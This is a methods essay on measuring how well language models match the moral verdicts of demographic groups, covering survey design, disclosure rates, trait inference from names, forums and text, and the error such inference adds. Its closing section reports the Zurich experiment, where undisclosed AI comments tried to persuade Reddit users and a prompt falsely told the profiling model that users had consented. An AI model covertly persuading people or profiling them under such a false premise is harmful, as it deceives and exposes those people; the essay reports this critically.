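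A hypothetical example shows what researchers can miss if they record only nationality. In both countries below, 30% of religious people and 80% of secular people accept the refusal to pay the brother's tuition. The countries differ only in the share of people who are religious.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Religious share of population | 70% | 30% |
| Secular share of population | 30% | 70% |
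| Everyone who accepts the refusal | 45% | 65% |

A researcher who knows only nationality will find a 20-point difference between the two countries and may attribute it to national culture, but will miss the 50-point difference between religious and secular people. If the two countries are the same size, nationality explains about 4% of the variation in verdicts and religion about 25%.

Now suppose a model accepts the refusal 45% of the time. It appears to match Country A perfectly, but its answers are 15 points from those of religious people and 35 points from those of secular people. A study without information about religion would miss this disagreement and overstate the model's alignment, so alignment measured this way is not always a lower bound.

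### Recording culture and religion

No single question records a person's culture. Each of the usual substitutes captures part of it:

| Variable | What it can indicate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | Current laws, institutions and media | Minorities, and people who grew up elsewhere |
| Language | Shared media and family background | Differences between countries with the same language |
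| Ethnicity | Community and ancestry | Differences within a group, and categories that change between countries |
| Migration history | Where a person or their parents learned social norms | How far they have kept or changed those norms |
| Religion | Shared teachings and community | Differences in belief and practice among members |

Researchers should ask about residence rather than infer it from an IP address, which locates a device and can place a traveler in the wrong country. Even a correct location doesn't show where someone grew up. A study of culture in several countries can use these questions:

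1. Which country do you live in now, and in which country did you mainly grow up?
2. In which countries were you and your parents born? If you moved to your present country, how old were you?
3. Which languages do you speak at home?
4. How would you describe your ethnic background? Do you see yourself as part of the ethnic majority where you live?
5. Do you belong to a religion or denomination? If so, which one?
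6. How religious are you, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very)?
7. Apart from special occasions, how often do you attend religious services? How often do you pray?

Respondents should be able to skip any question, and "no religion" must be a separate answer from "prefer not to say". The religious options should be detailed enough for the countries surveyed. "Christian" may be too broad in Europe, where Protestants and Orthodox Christians can differ considerably. As with politics, these questions should come after the dilemmas.

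Researchers should also record the language in which each person took the survey. Translators can check the wording by translating it back into the original language, as Awad and colleagues did for the trolley dilemmas. In the main Moral Machine study, the same clusters appeared among visitors who saw only the pictures, which suggests that the written descriptions did not produce the clusters. Researchers who use text dilemmas can't make that check, so they should at least test the model in the same languages that the participants used.

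Sample size limits how many of these variables a study can use at once. In a national sample of 1,000, a religious minority that makes up 10% of the population will account for about 100 people, and dividing them further by practice or migration history would leave very small groups. As with small political parties, researchers should decide in advance which groups matter and recruit more people from them.

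A pooled gap across several countries also depends on how the countries are weighted. If the aim is to describe all their inhabitants, each country should be weighted by its population. Wightman and colleagues instead avoided population weights so that large countries would not dominate the result. Either choice is defensible, but the report should state which one was used and give the result for each country.

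## What people disclose about themselves, asked and unasked

Questions about party, age, gender and religion help only if people answer them, and researchers who work with existing text can't ask any. Whether researchers can learn a person's traits therefore depends on how the data was collected as well as on how private people consider those traits.

### Who answers in alignment datasets

PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, has unusually detailed records of the raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they matched samples of 300 people to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would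 not dominate the sample.

The PRISM survey covered age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list of groups works everywhere, and the researchers then sorted the answers into categories. The researchers did not ask about political party or ideology, so nobody can use PRISM to measure a partisan gap.

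Every demographic question offered "prefer not to say". A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lists how many of the 1,500 chose it:

| Trait | Preferred not to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 0.1% |
| Gender | 4 | 0.3% |
| Education | 9 | 0.6% |
| Employment | 23 | 1.5% |
| Marital status | 23 | 1.5% |
| Religion | 59 | 3.9% |
| Ethnicity | 86 | 5.7% |

People were more reluctant to give their religion or ethnicity than their age or gender, but about 96% still stated their religion. Russo and colleagues describe religious background as inaccessible, which may be true of their forum but not of a survey. The rates probably overstate people's willingness to disclose a little, since those who dislike personal questions are less likely to join a research panel.

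Even when few people refuse to answer, a study can have too few participants in some groups. PRISM's participants all spoke English, 65% were white and 7% were 65 or older. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa. The sample included 31 Muslims and five Hindus. Those numbers are too small for useful estimates, so researchers can learn almost nothing about most religions from PRISM, even though it records participants' religion well.

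PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and some groups favored different topics, so the groups' ratings are harder to compare. Kirk and colleagues note that another dataset, DICES, provides demographics for several raters of each conversation, so researchers can compare how different groups rated the same conversation.

Older datasets often recorded less. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a collection of everyday moral and social norms, relied on 137 crowdworkers. Of these, 89% identified as white and 7% (about ten people) as Black, and 85% were between 21 and 49. For politics, the researchers used the voting record of each worker's home state, so a Democrat in a solidly Republican state would have received a Republican score.

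The public version of that dataset leaves out the workers' demographics. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compares groups by gender, age and income, which its researchers had to request from the dataset's creators. Anyone planning to reuse a dataset should check that the released files include the demographics described in the paper.

### Missing answers and weighting

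Survey researchers distinguish unit non-response, when a person does not take part at all, from item non-response, when a participant skips a question. PRISM's follow-up had high unit non-response, with only 530 of the 1,500 participants returning two years later. Of those who returned, 26% were aged 55 or over, compared with 20% of the original sample. Two years of aging may account for part of the change.

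Item non-response that looks trivial in a whole sample can make estimates for a small group very uncertain. Suppose half of PRISM's 487 Christians and half of its 31 Muslims called some act acceptable. If the 59 people who withheld their religion were all Christians, the true figure for Christians in the sample could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. If they were all Muslims, the figure for Muslims could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Neither extreme is likely, but the width of the second range is a reason not to read much into the answers of 31 people.

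The usual remedy for an unbalanced sample is weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily than others':

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose half of a population is under 40, but a sample of 100 contains 80 people under 40 and 20 older people. If 70% of the younger participants and 40% of the older ones accept an act, the unweighted acceptance rate is 64%. Weighting each older person by 2.5 and each younger person by 0.625 gives 55%, which is correct for the population if the participants in each age group judge like other people in that group.

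Older people who join online panels may be more permissive than older people in general. If 40% of those on the panel accept the act but only 20% of all older people do, the true figure for the population is 45%, while the age-weighted estimate is still 55%. Weighting by age also leaves the older group's own figure at 40%, so it can improve the estimate of the gap between a model and the whole population, but not the gap between a model and older people. Correcting the second estimate would require weighting within the older group, for example by education or religion, and reliable population figures for those traits.

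Weighting also can't restore a group that is absent, and it makes estimates less precise. In the example, the 100 weighted answers give about the same precision as 64 unweighted ones. If a group has only five members, a large weight mainly magnifies the effect of which five happened to take part. A study can't weight people by a trait they withheld. Like non-binary respondents, they should stay in the pooled gap, and the study should also report their verdicts separately.

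### What people tell ChatGPT

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined what people reveal when nobody has asked. They recruited people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through the crowdwork site Clickworker. The participants donated their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 1,242,109 messages. A language model flagged 428,865 of these (34.5%) as containing personal information and sorted them into 20 categories. Half of the users had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

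The table shows results for work and for the traits most relevant to moral judgment. Multiplying a category's share of flagged messages by 0.345 gives its share of all messages.

| Category | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.14% | 8.7% | 107,800 |
| Religion | 2.98% | 1.0% | 12,800 |
| Ethnicity and citizenship | 2.40% | 0.8% | 10,300 |
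| Political views | 1.50% | 0.5% | 6,400 |
| Age | 1.47% | 0.5% | 6,300 |
| Gender | 0.27% | 0.1% | 1,200 |

In the audit, religion came up about twice as often as age or politics, and 11 times as often as gender. Russo and colleagues had assumed that people volunteer their age, gender and party but not their religion. They were writing about Reddit, where habits differ, but the audit shows that their assumption does not hold generally.

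The share of messages that disclose a trait can differ widely from the share of users who disclose it. Suppose 1,000 people each send 1,000 messages, and 1% of the million messages mention the sender's religion. Those 10,000 messages could come from ten people who mention it in every message or from all 1,000 people mentioning it ten times each, so the share of users who disclosed their religion could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

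The difference matters most for gender, which a person needs to state only once. The audit found about 1,160 messages in that category, slightly more than the 1,057 users whom Zaman and Garimella kept for their later analysis, so in principle all of those users could have stated their gender. Religion may come up repeatedly because people ask about prayers, holidays and scripture. For an alignment study, the useful figure is the share of users who disclosed each trait at least once, which can't be calculated from the published table.

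The labeling method probably also widened the difference between religion and gender. The model was instructed to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly indicated otherwise, so a student's question about Ramadan for a school essay could count as a disclosure of religion. Each message could receive only one label, so "As a 25-year-old Christian woman, what should I do?" would add to only one category although it discloses three traits, and "as a single mother" might count under family life instead of gender.

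Zaman and Garimella coded 200 flagged messages by hand to check that the 20 categories covered everything, but they give no error rate for individual categories. If the model wrongly labeled one flagged message in a hundred as religious, those mistakes would make up a third of the religion category. Religion's lead over gender is too large for modest errors to explain, but such errors could easily change the order of age and political views.

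The results may not hold elsewhere. The donors were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, and they had agreed to share their chats. Disclosure also varied by country. Ethnicity and citizenship made up 5.2% of Nigerian users' flagged messages, more than twice the overall figure. A similar audit in Sweden or Japan might find much less disclosure about religion.

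The donors also disclosed personal traits when asked. A group of 212 in India answered a longer survey that covered religion, caste, income and how they had voted in 2024. Researchers who can contact the users have little reason to search their chats for the same information.

### What people say they share

People's general attitudes to privacy are a poor guide to what they share. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) combined responses from 1,000 people in five studies of AI and chatbots. One study asked how often people share information such as their name, email address or phone number with a chatbot, from "never" to "usually". A participant under 30 agreed that it usually bothered them when online companies asked for personal information, but reported often sharing these details with chatbots.

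That combination is common and is known as the privacy paradox. Flemings and Annavaram gave language models details about each person and had them predict that person's answers about sharing data. The best model was right only 40.4% of the time, and stated privacy attitudes alone were often not the most useful information. So asking forum users how much they value privacy would not reliably identify who discloses. These surveys also rely on self-reports, and people may forget or understate what they have typed into a chatbot over several months.

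People seem to care how a system learns about them. Participants in *PRISM-X* viewed personalization based on their stated preferences more favorably than methods that used their demographics, chat history or psychological profile without asking.

### Age and gender on Reddit

Reddit users often introduce themselves with a tag such as "25F", meaning a 25-year-old woman. The tag helps readers follow a story about several people, so it is common in posts and rare in comments. An alignment study that uses forum verdicts, however, requires data on the commenters' traits.

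Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, searched 456,200 posts on r/AmITheAsshole for the writer's age and gender. They accepted these only if a text-matching rule and a language model agreed on both, since each made mistakes alone. The rule classified the writer of "I'm 24" as a 24-year-old man because it treated the "m" as "male", and the model sometimes inferred a writer's gender from a phrase such as "my husband". By this strict test, 119,063 posts (26%) stated both age and gender.

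Hou and colleagues looked for commenters' age and gender in posts that the same people had written on the forum. They found both for 40,030 of about 1.94 million commenters, or 2%. Most of the others had never posted there, so they had no story in which to state their age and gender.

Searching more of a person's writing turns up more of what they disclose about themselves. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) searched the writing of about 13,000 active commenters, each with more than five verdicts, for tags and for phrases such as "I am a woman".

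| People | Age and gender both stated | Gender stated | Age stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of 456,200 posts | 26% | – | – |
| 1.94 million commenters | 2% | – | – |
| 13,000 active commenters | – | 42% | 16% |

Hou and colleagues' final dataset covers commenters with known traits. Women wrote 81% of its 126,716 comments, and the middle 80% of commenter ages ran from 20 to 38. The forum may be mostly young women, but most commenters have not stated their age or gender, so researchers have no population figures to weight toward. Despite the large number of comments, the data also include too few people over 60 to estimate a gap for that age group.

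When a post includes a tag, the tag is part of what commenters judge. Hou and colleagues found that commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to side with a writer of their own gender, after adjusting for differences in the posts and the people. Women wrote about two-thirds of the judged posts, so female commenters judged a writer of their own gender more often than male commenters did. This alone would make women about one percentage point more likely than men to side with the writer overall. The effect is small, but it is another reason to have men and women judge the same posts with the same tags.

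In *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) found that the odds of a negative verdict were 2.2 times as high for men as for women in 33,421 posts with stated demographics. They then matched men's and women's posts about similar situations. In the pairs that human raters also considered similar, men received negative verdicts only 3 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 points less often to 16 points more often. That interval is too wide to rule out some bias, but much of the original difference appears to come from men and women posting different stories. A researcher who had only the raw verdicts could have mistaken that difference for prejudice against men.

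### When disclosers judge differently

A similar problem arises among judges if those who disclose a trait reach different verdicts from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 religious commenters judge the writer who refused to pay the brother's tuition, and half of them accept the refusal. Those who fault the writer are more likely to mention their faith, because they use it to explain why family comes first:

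| Verdict | Religious commenters | Share who mention religion | Identified as religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Wrong | 500 | 10% | 50 |

The researcher can identify 60 religious commenters, of whom 10 accept the refusal. The estimated acceptance rate for the group is therefore 17%, but the true rate is 50%. Collecting ten times as many comments would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 50%.

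The measured group gap is 3 points for a model that accepts the refusal 20% of the time and 63 points for one that accepts it 80% of the time, but the true gap is 30 points in both cases. Differences between people who disclose and people who don't can therefore make a model look better or worse aligned than it is.

The size of the error depends on how many people disclose and how different they are:

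error = (1 − share who disclose) × (disclosers' rate − silent members' rate)

In the example, 6% disclose, and 52% of the silent members accept the refusal, so the error is 0.94 × (17 − 52), or about −33 points. Asking reduces the error by getting more people to disclose. If disclosers and silent members of a group differ by 30 points, the estimate is off by about 29 points when 2% disclose, as among the Reddit commenters, and by about 1 point when 96% do, as for religion in PRISM.

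Hou and colleagues took traits from a person's other posts, which avoids the worst of the problem because the disclosure doesn't depend on the verdict under study. But people who tell their own stories on a forum may still judge differently from people who only comment. Hou and colleagues found no strong differences between disclosers and other users in how much they posted or how long their comments were. However, the researchers did not compare verdicts, and they included only people who had both posted and commented, about one commenter in nine.

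Because verdicts are public, researchers can easily compare commenters who disclose their age and gender with those who don't, by checking whether the two groups accept the writer's conduct equally often on posts that both judged. A large difference would be a clear warning that disclosers may be unrepresentative, but a small one would be only partly reassuring. Older disclosers could be more lenient than other older people while younger disclosers were harsher than their peers, and these differences could cancel out.

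Without a survey of the commenters who don't disclose their group, a study can only show how much they could change the result. Suppose 2% of a group disclose, 60% of those accept an act, and the researcher thinks the acceptance rate among the other members could be up to 10 points higher or lower. The group's true rate could then be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. For a model that accepts the act 62% of the time, the study should report a group gap of between 0 and 12 points rather than the measured 2 points.

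## Inferring undisclosed attributes and estimating the error

When people have not disclosed a trait and researchers cannot ask them, researchers can estimate it from names and addresses, from where people post, or from what they write. Whether researchers may do so is a separate question of ethics and law. All three methods produce errors, which can make a difference between groups look smaller or larger than it is, or hide it entirely.

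### Names and places

Most tools that infer gender look up a first name in reference data, such as a register of births. If 77% of the Leslies in the data are women, a tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%. The reference data may also come from the wrong population. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy.

*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the results of tools that infer demographics from names with the self-reports of 19,924 people who had published social science articles. The most popular gender tool, Genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of them overall, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabeled 43% of Chinese women, and it was wrong about every non-binary person because it offers only two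 genders.

For race and ethnicity, the standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with a home address. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the rule, which multiplies three figures for each group and then scales the results to add up to 1:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group) × P(surname | group) × P(place | group)

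Suppose a population is 80% White and 20% Black, and 0.5% of White people and 1% of Black people have a certain surname. White people with that surname make up 0.4% of the population and Black people with it make up 0.2%, so based on the surname alone, a person who has it has a 33% chance of being Black. If the person's neighborhood is home to 0.1% of all White people and 0.4% of all Black people, the chance rises to 67%.

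Including the address makes a large difference to accuracy. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested several tools for inferring race on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own. Using surnames alone, one common tool labeled 82% of Black voters as White. Adding the census tract, a small neighborhood unit, raised the share of Black voters it labeled correctly from 17% to 63%.

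Marriage adds another source of error. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) reports that surname-based guesses are noticeably less accurate for Asian and Hispanic women than for men of the same groups. Among women who have another surname as their middle name, using that name instead improved the guesses for those whose partner was of another race.

Language models can also classify names, but they often leave them unlabeled. In Pipal and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled only half of the voters. Its labels were correct for 89% of those, the highest accuracy of any tool, but an older classifier called pyethnicity did slightly better on the voters that both tools labeled. Haiku returned "unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, which is the main reason its labels gave an average age difference between White and Black voters of 10.3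 years instead of the true 4.3.

Discarding uncertain guesses can cause a similar problem. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) reports that guessing gender from first names was correct for 94% of surveyed transit riders, but for an average of 87% of those with Black and Asian names. The researchers kept the uncertain guesses because a 90% confidence threshold would have disproportionately excluded women and riders of color.

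Name-based methods can work for panels and voter files, which contain real names. Most forum users go by pseudonyms, so researchers have to rely on the users' activity or writing.

### Activity

Like Russo and colleagues, researchers can estimate commenters' traits from the forums where they have posted. The main method for scoring forums in this way comes from Waller and Anderson (2021), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, who placed 10,006 Reddit forums, or subreddits, on axes for age, gender and American partisanship:

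1. Collect the record of who commented where. Theirs covered 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018.
2. Represent each forum as a point in a 150-dimensional space, with forums close together if similar people comment in them. The software was a version of word2vec, which normally places words according to the contexts they appear in. Here forums took the place of words and users the place of contexts, and the text of the comments played no part.
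3. Choose a seed pair of forums that differ mainly in the trait. The pairs were r/AskMen and r/AskWomen for gender, r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups for age, and r/democrats and r/Conservative for partisanship.
4. Find nine more pairs of similar forums that differ in almost the same direction, such as r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters.
5. Average the ten differences to get an axis.
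6. Score every forum by its position on the axis, which reflects its similarity to the forums at one end minus its similarity to those at the other.

The gender scores of forums for occupations, such as r/pharmacy and r/Carpentry, had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of women in those occupations. The evidence for the partisan axis is more mixed. The axis separated forums that described themselves as left-wing from those that described themselves as right-wing very well. But the correlation between the scores of city forums and the Republican margin in the 2016 presidential vote was only 0.39 (0.42 in the paper's methods section), so the scores account for less than a fifth of the variation between cities. This may be partly because a city's Reddit users are not typical of its voters. The partisan scores also depend on the choice of seeds. When Waller and Anderson replaced the original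 seeds with r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with the originals.

Researchers can average these scores to describe a person, either to sort commenters into groups or to describe them in a prompt:

user's score = sum of (comments in each forum × that forum's score) / total comments

Waller and Anderson used such averages to track changes in users' political activity, counting only months in which a user had made at least 10 comments. The invented user below has commented in three forums. The scores are in standard deviations from the average forum, and a negative score means a forum is politically to the left of that average.

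| Forum | Comments | Partisan score | Comments × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive politics | 10 | −4.0 | −40 |
| Cooking | 30 | −0.5 | −15 |
| Cars | 20 | +1.0 | +20 |
| Total | 60 | | −35 |

The user's score is −35 / 60 = −0.58, slightly to the left. If only political forums counted, it would be −4.0, which is extreme. If the user then wrote 30 comments in a conservative forum with a score of +3.0, just to argue with its members, the overall score would become +0.61. A researcher who split users at zero would then classify the user as right-leaning instead of left-leaning.

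Waller and Anderson warn that their scores are "measures of social associations, not individual characteristics", and say in a blog post about the work, *Quantifying social media's social structure*, that the technique describes whole communities. The correlation of 0.89 therefore doesn't measure how often the method gets one person's gender right. In a forum where 80% of commenters are men, the other 20% get the same masculine score.

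An alignment study that splits commenters by these scores compares people with different interests. If a woman who posts mostly about carpentry also judges dilemmas more like men do, the split puts her with the men and may exaggerate the difference between the sexes. Without self-reports to check the labels, it is more accurate to call the groups "users of masculine-associated forums" and "users of feminine-associated forums" than "men" and "women".

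### Text read by a language model

Zaman and Garimella cite Staab and colleagues (2024), who showed that language models could infer personal attributes from public Reddit profiles with high accuracy. Zaman and Garimella ran their own test on 1,057 of the users in their ChatGPT audit, whose age, gender and country they knew. They removed messages that openly stated a demographic trait, then had Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, infer all three traits from the remaining messages.

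The gender results illustrate the usual measures of accuracy. Zaman and Garimella report that the model labeled 165 of the 360 women as men. The other counts below are approximate and calculated from their published rates.

| | Labeled women | Labeled men | No usable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 women | 180 | 165 | 15 |
| 697 men | 57 | 620 | 20 |

Precision is the share of people given a label who really belong to that group. For women it is 180 / 237 = 0.76, and for men 620 / 785 = 0.79. Recall is the share of a group that the model finds, which is 180 / 360 = 0.50 for women and 0.89 for men. F1 combines the two:

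F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives about 0.6 for women. A tool needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. A weighted F1 averages the scores of all the groups, with larger groups counting for more:

| Trait | Language model | Simpler text classifier | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
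| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The model correctly classified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Because there were few of them, this barely affected the weighted F1 for age, but the unweighted average across the four age brackets would be 0.38. A study that used these labels would have no usable data on older adults, whatever the model's overall score, so researchers should check recall for every group they plan to compare.

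Weighted F1 can also make a model appear to identify users' religion when it mostly guesses the most common one. Among 212 Indian users, the model's weighted F1 for religion was 0.71. If 80% of them were Hindu, roughly the share in India's population, always guessing "Hindu" would also score 0.71.

The errors followed stereotypes. In 600 sampled explanations, Zaman and Garimella found that the model associated technical topics with men, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. They note that other models might infer more or refuse the task.

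In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) report that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred from 240 conversations. But another language model played the users, as characters based on survey profiles. Such characters may show their traits in more typical ways than real people do, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately a model can infer forum commenters' attributes.

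### How errors shrink a gap

Suppose 70% of women and 50% of men accept the refusal to pay the brother's tuition, and a researcher labels them with the precision that the model achieved. The people labeled women are 76% women and 24% men, and those labeled men are 79% men and 21% women. If errors are unrelated to the verdict:

acceptance among people labeled women = 0.76 × 70% + 0.24 × 50% = 65%

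acceptance among people labeled men = 0.79 × 50% + 0.21 × 70% = 54%

The true 20-point difference has shrunk to 11 points. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, credits the general result to Aigner (1973): two mixed groups differ less than two pure ones. With two groups, the size of the reduction depends only on the two precisions:

measured difference = true difference × (precision for women + precision for men − 1)

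The factor here is 0.76 + 0.79 − 1 = 0.55, regardless of sample size. It would be 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels assigned at random.

The same errors affect a model's scores. If the model accepts the refusal 70% of the time, its true gap is 0 points for women and 20 for men, but the inferred labels give gaps of about 5 and 16. The model therefore appears to match the two groups more equally than it does, although the pooled gap is unaffected because it doesn't use the labels. The study overstates the model's alignment with men, so here too the result is not a lower bound.

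Precision also depends on the mix of women and men in the sample. If the model made errors at the same rates in a sample that was 80% women, precision would be 0.96 for women but only 0.33 for men, because many of the people labeled men would be misclassified women. The factor would fall to 0.29, and the 20-point difference would appear to be about 6 points. A researcher therefore can't simply apply the 0.55 from one study to a forum with a different mix of users.

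Labeling errors especially affect data on small groups. Suppose 200 of 10,000 commenters belong to a religious minority, and a tool identifies all of them but also mislabels 1% of everyone else as members. About a third of the labeled group, 98 people, then don't belong in it, even though the tool is right about 99% of commenters.

### When errors depend on the verdict

The factor of 0.55 is based on the assumption that the women the model recognizes judge like those it misses. This may not hold, since the model tended to miss women who discussed technical subjects. In each row below, 70% of all women and 50% of all men accept the refusal, so the true difference is 20 points. The rows differ only in how the women who accept are split between those the model recognizes and those it misses.

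| Recognized women who accept | Missed women who accept | Labeled women who accept | Labeled men who accept | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 54% | 11 points |
| 90% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 60% | 80% | 58% | 56% | 1 point |

Dividing the measured difference by 0.55 recovers 20 points in the first row, but gives 55 in the second and about 2 in the third, so the correction can make the estimate worse.

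In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) describe an extreme case in which a bank approves loans for everyone in a rich neighborhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighborhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B makes up the rest, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. A researcher who labels everyone in the rich neighborhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B finds rates of 100% and 0%. The measured gap is 100 points instead of 40 because the neighborhood determines both the label and the loan. Labels based on forum activity carry a similar risk if the forums people choose reflect the values behind their verdicts.

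Farahat used a language model to label which of 35,618 job postings were remote. Almost all the jobs it labeled remote were remote, so the usual check of precision would have looked excellent. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. As a result, the estimated pay difference between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small.

Researchers can remove one source of correlation between inference errors and verdicts by excluding the comments that contain the verdicts from the text used for inference. Otherwise the model may identify religious commenters mainly when they cite their faith to condemn the writer, which would repeat the problem with voluntary disclosure. Even without those comments, the remaining errors may still be related to the verdict.

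### Correcting the estimate

The most reliable way to estimate the error is with a validation sample, in which some of the people studied report the trait themselves. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that nobody can reasonably estimate the error of name-based inference in a new setting without such reports. It cites overall error rates from 4.6% to 86% for different tools, and up to 100% for some groups. The sample should be random and include people with every label and people the tool couldn't label, because checking only those labeled religious would not reveal how many religious people the tool missed.

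If researchers know the verdicts of the people in the validation sample, they can measure the bias directly:

corrected difference = difference by inferred label in the full sample + (difference by self-report − difference by inferred label, both in the validation sample)

Suppose the difference between two groups in the full sample is 30 points using inferred labels. In the validation sample, it is 31 points using inferred labels and 21 using self-reports, so the corrected difference is 30 + (21 − 31) = 20 points. Farahat applies this kind of correction within subgroups, and it works even when errors depend on the outcome. But the size of the validation sample limits the precision of the correction, so when the inferred labels are poor, it may be better to spend the money on surveying more people and use only self-reports.

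If researchers know a tool's error rates only from another dataset that lacks the verdicts, they can divide the measured difference by the factor, provided the rates apply to the new population and errors don't depend on the verdict. They should also allow for uncertainty in the factor. If the precisions of 0.76 and 0.79 each came from 200 people, the 95% range for the factor would be about 0.47 to 0.63, and an 11-point measured difference would correspond to a true one of 17 to 24 points. That range doesn't include uncertainty in the verdicts. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) presents a method that accounts for both sources of uncertainty by repeatedly simulating true and inferred labels together.

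Using probabilities instead of labels can understate differences between groups even more than labels do. A voter with a 67% chance of being Black counts as 0.67 of a Black voter and 0.33 of a White one, so that voter's answer contributes to both groups' averages and pulls them together. When Pipal and colleagues measured the difference between White and Black voters in Democratic registration, labels understated it by 36% to 65% and probability weights by 58% to 81%. Weights were more useful for estimating what share of the sample was Black.

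A correction called BIRDiE did much better. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race living in the same area. As a simplified example, suppose everyone is either Black or White. People with one surname are 80% Black and 62% of them accept an act, while people with another surname are 20% Black and 38% of them accept it. Under BIRDiE's assumption, the 60-point difference in racial makeup accounts for the whole 24-point difference in acceptance, so Black and White people must differ by 24 / 0.60 = 40 points. If the two surnames were equally common, probability weights would give a difference of only 14 points.

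McCartan and colleagues, who developed BIRDiE, tested it on party registration in North Carolina. The true difference between White and Black voters was 54.6 points. The most popular existing method estimated it at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE at 48.5. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, BIRDiE came within 3 points of the true value. Moral judgments may fit BIRDiE's assumption less well. Among White Americans, for example, an Irish or Italian surname can indicate a Catholic background, which might affect their judgments. Applying the same idea to forums would be even harder to justify, because it would mean assuming that men who post about carpentry judge like all other men.

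When no such assumption is plausible, researchers can calculate bounds, the largest and smallest differences consistent with the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that if no dataset records both group and outcome, the difference can generally be known only as a range. Suppose 80% of a forum's commenters are women and the rest are men, and 65% of all commenters judge an act acceptable. If all the men judge it acceptable, about 56% of the women do too, and if none of the men do, about 81% of the women do. The women's acceptance rate could therefore be anywhere from 44 percentage points below the men's to 81 points above it.

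*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses two simple estimates as the ends of a narrower range. In the surname example, these would be the 14 points from probability weights and the 40 points from comparing surnames. The true difference lies between them if two relationships have the same sign: the relationship between race and verdict among people with the same estimated probability, and the relationship between estimated probability and verdict among people of the same race. Researchers can use a small validation sample to check whether this is likely. Those who can't obtain one should report the wider bounds and not present the difference between inferred groups as a difference between the real ones.

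## The ethics and law of inferring personal attributes

Researchers sometimes should not infer a personal attribute, even when the inference is accurate enough for their analysis. People may object to the guess itself, however the study uses it, and in the EU some inferences need a specific legal justification. The best-known dispute over such inferences involves an experiment linked to the University of Zurich, in which researchers inferred Reddit users' traits without their knowledge.

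### The Zurich experiment

On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that persuade them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers replied to 1,061 posts with comments, without disclosing that AI wrote them. Their anonymous write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. One used only the post, and another came from a model trained on earlier replies that had won deltas. For the third, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other models then used these guesses to tailor the argument.

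The profiling prompt appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In it, the researchers told the model that the users, who knew nothing about the study, had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

After excluding deleted posts, the researchers had 478 left. Tailored replies won a delta 18.0% of the time and generic ones 16.8%, compared with 2.7% for human replies. With about 160 posts in each condition, the margin of error on the 1.2-point difference is about 8 points, so the experiment did not show that profiling helped. The write-up does not report whether the researchers checked their guesses against what posters had said about themselves.

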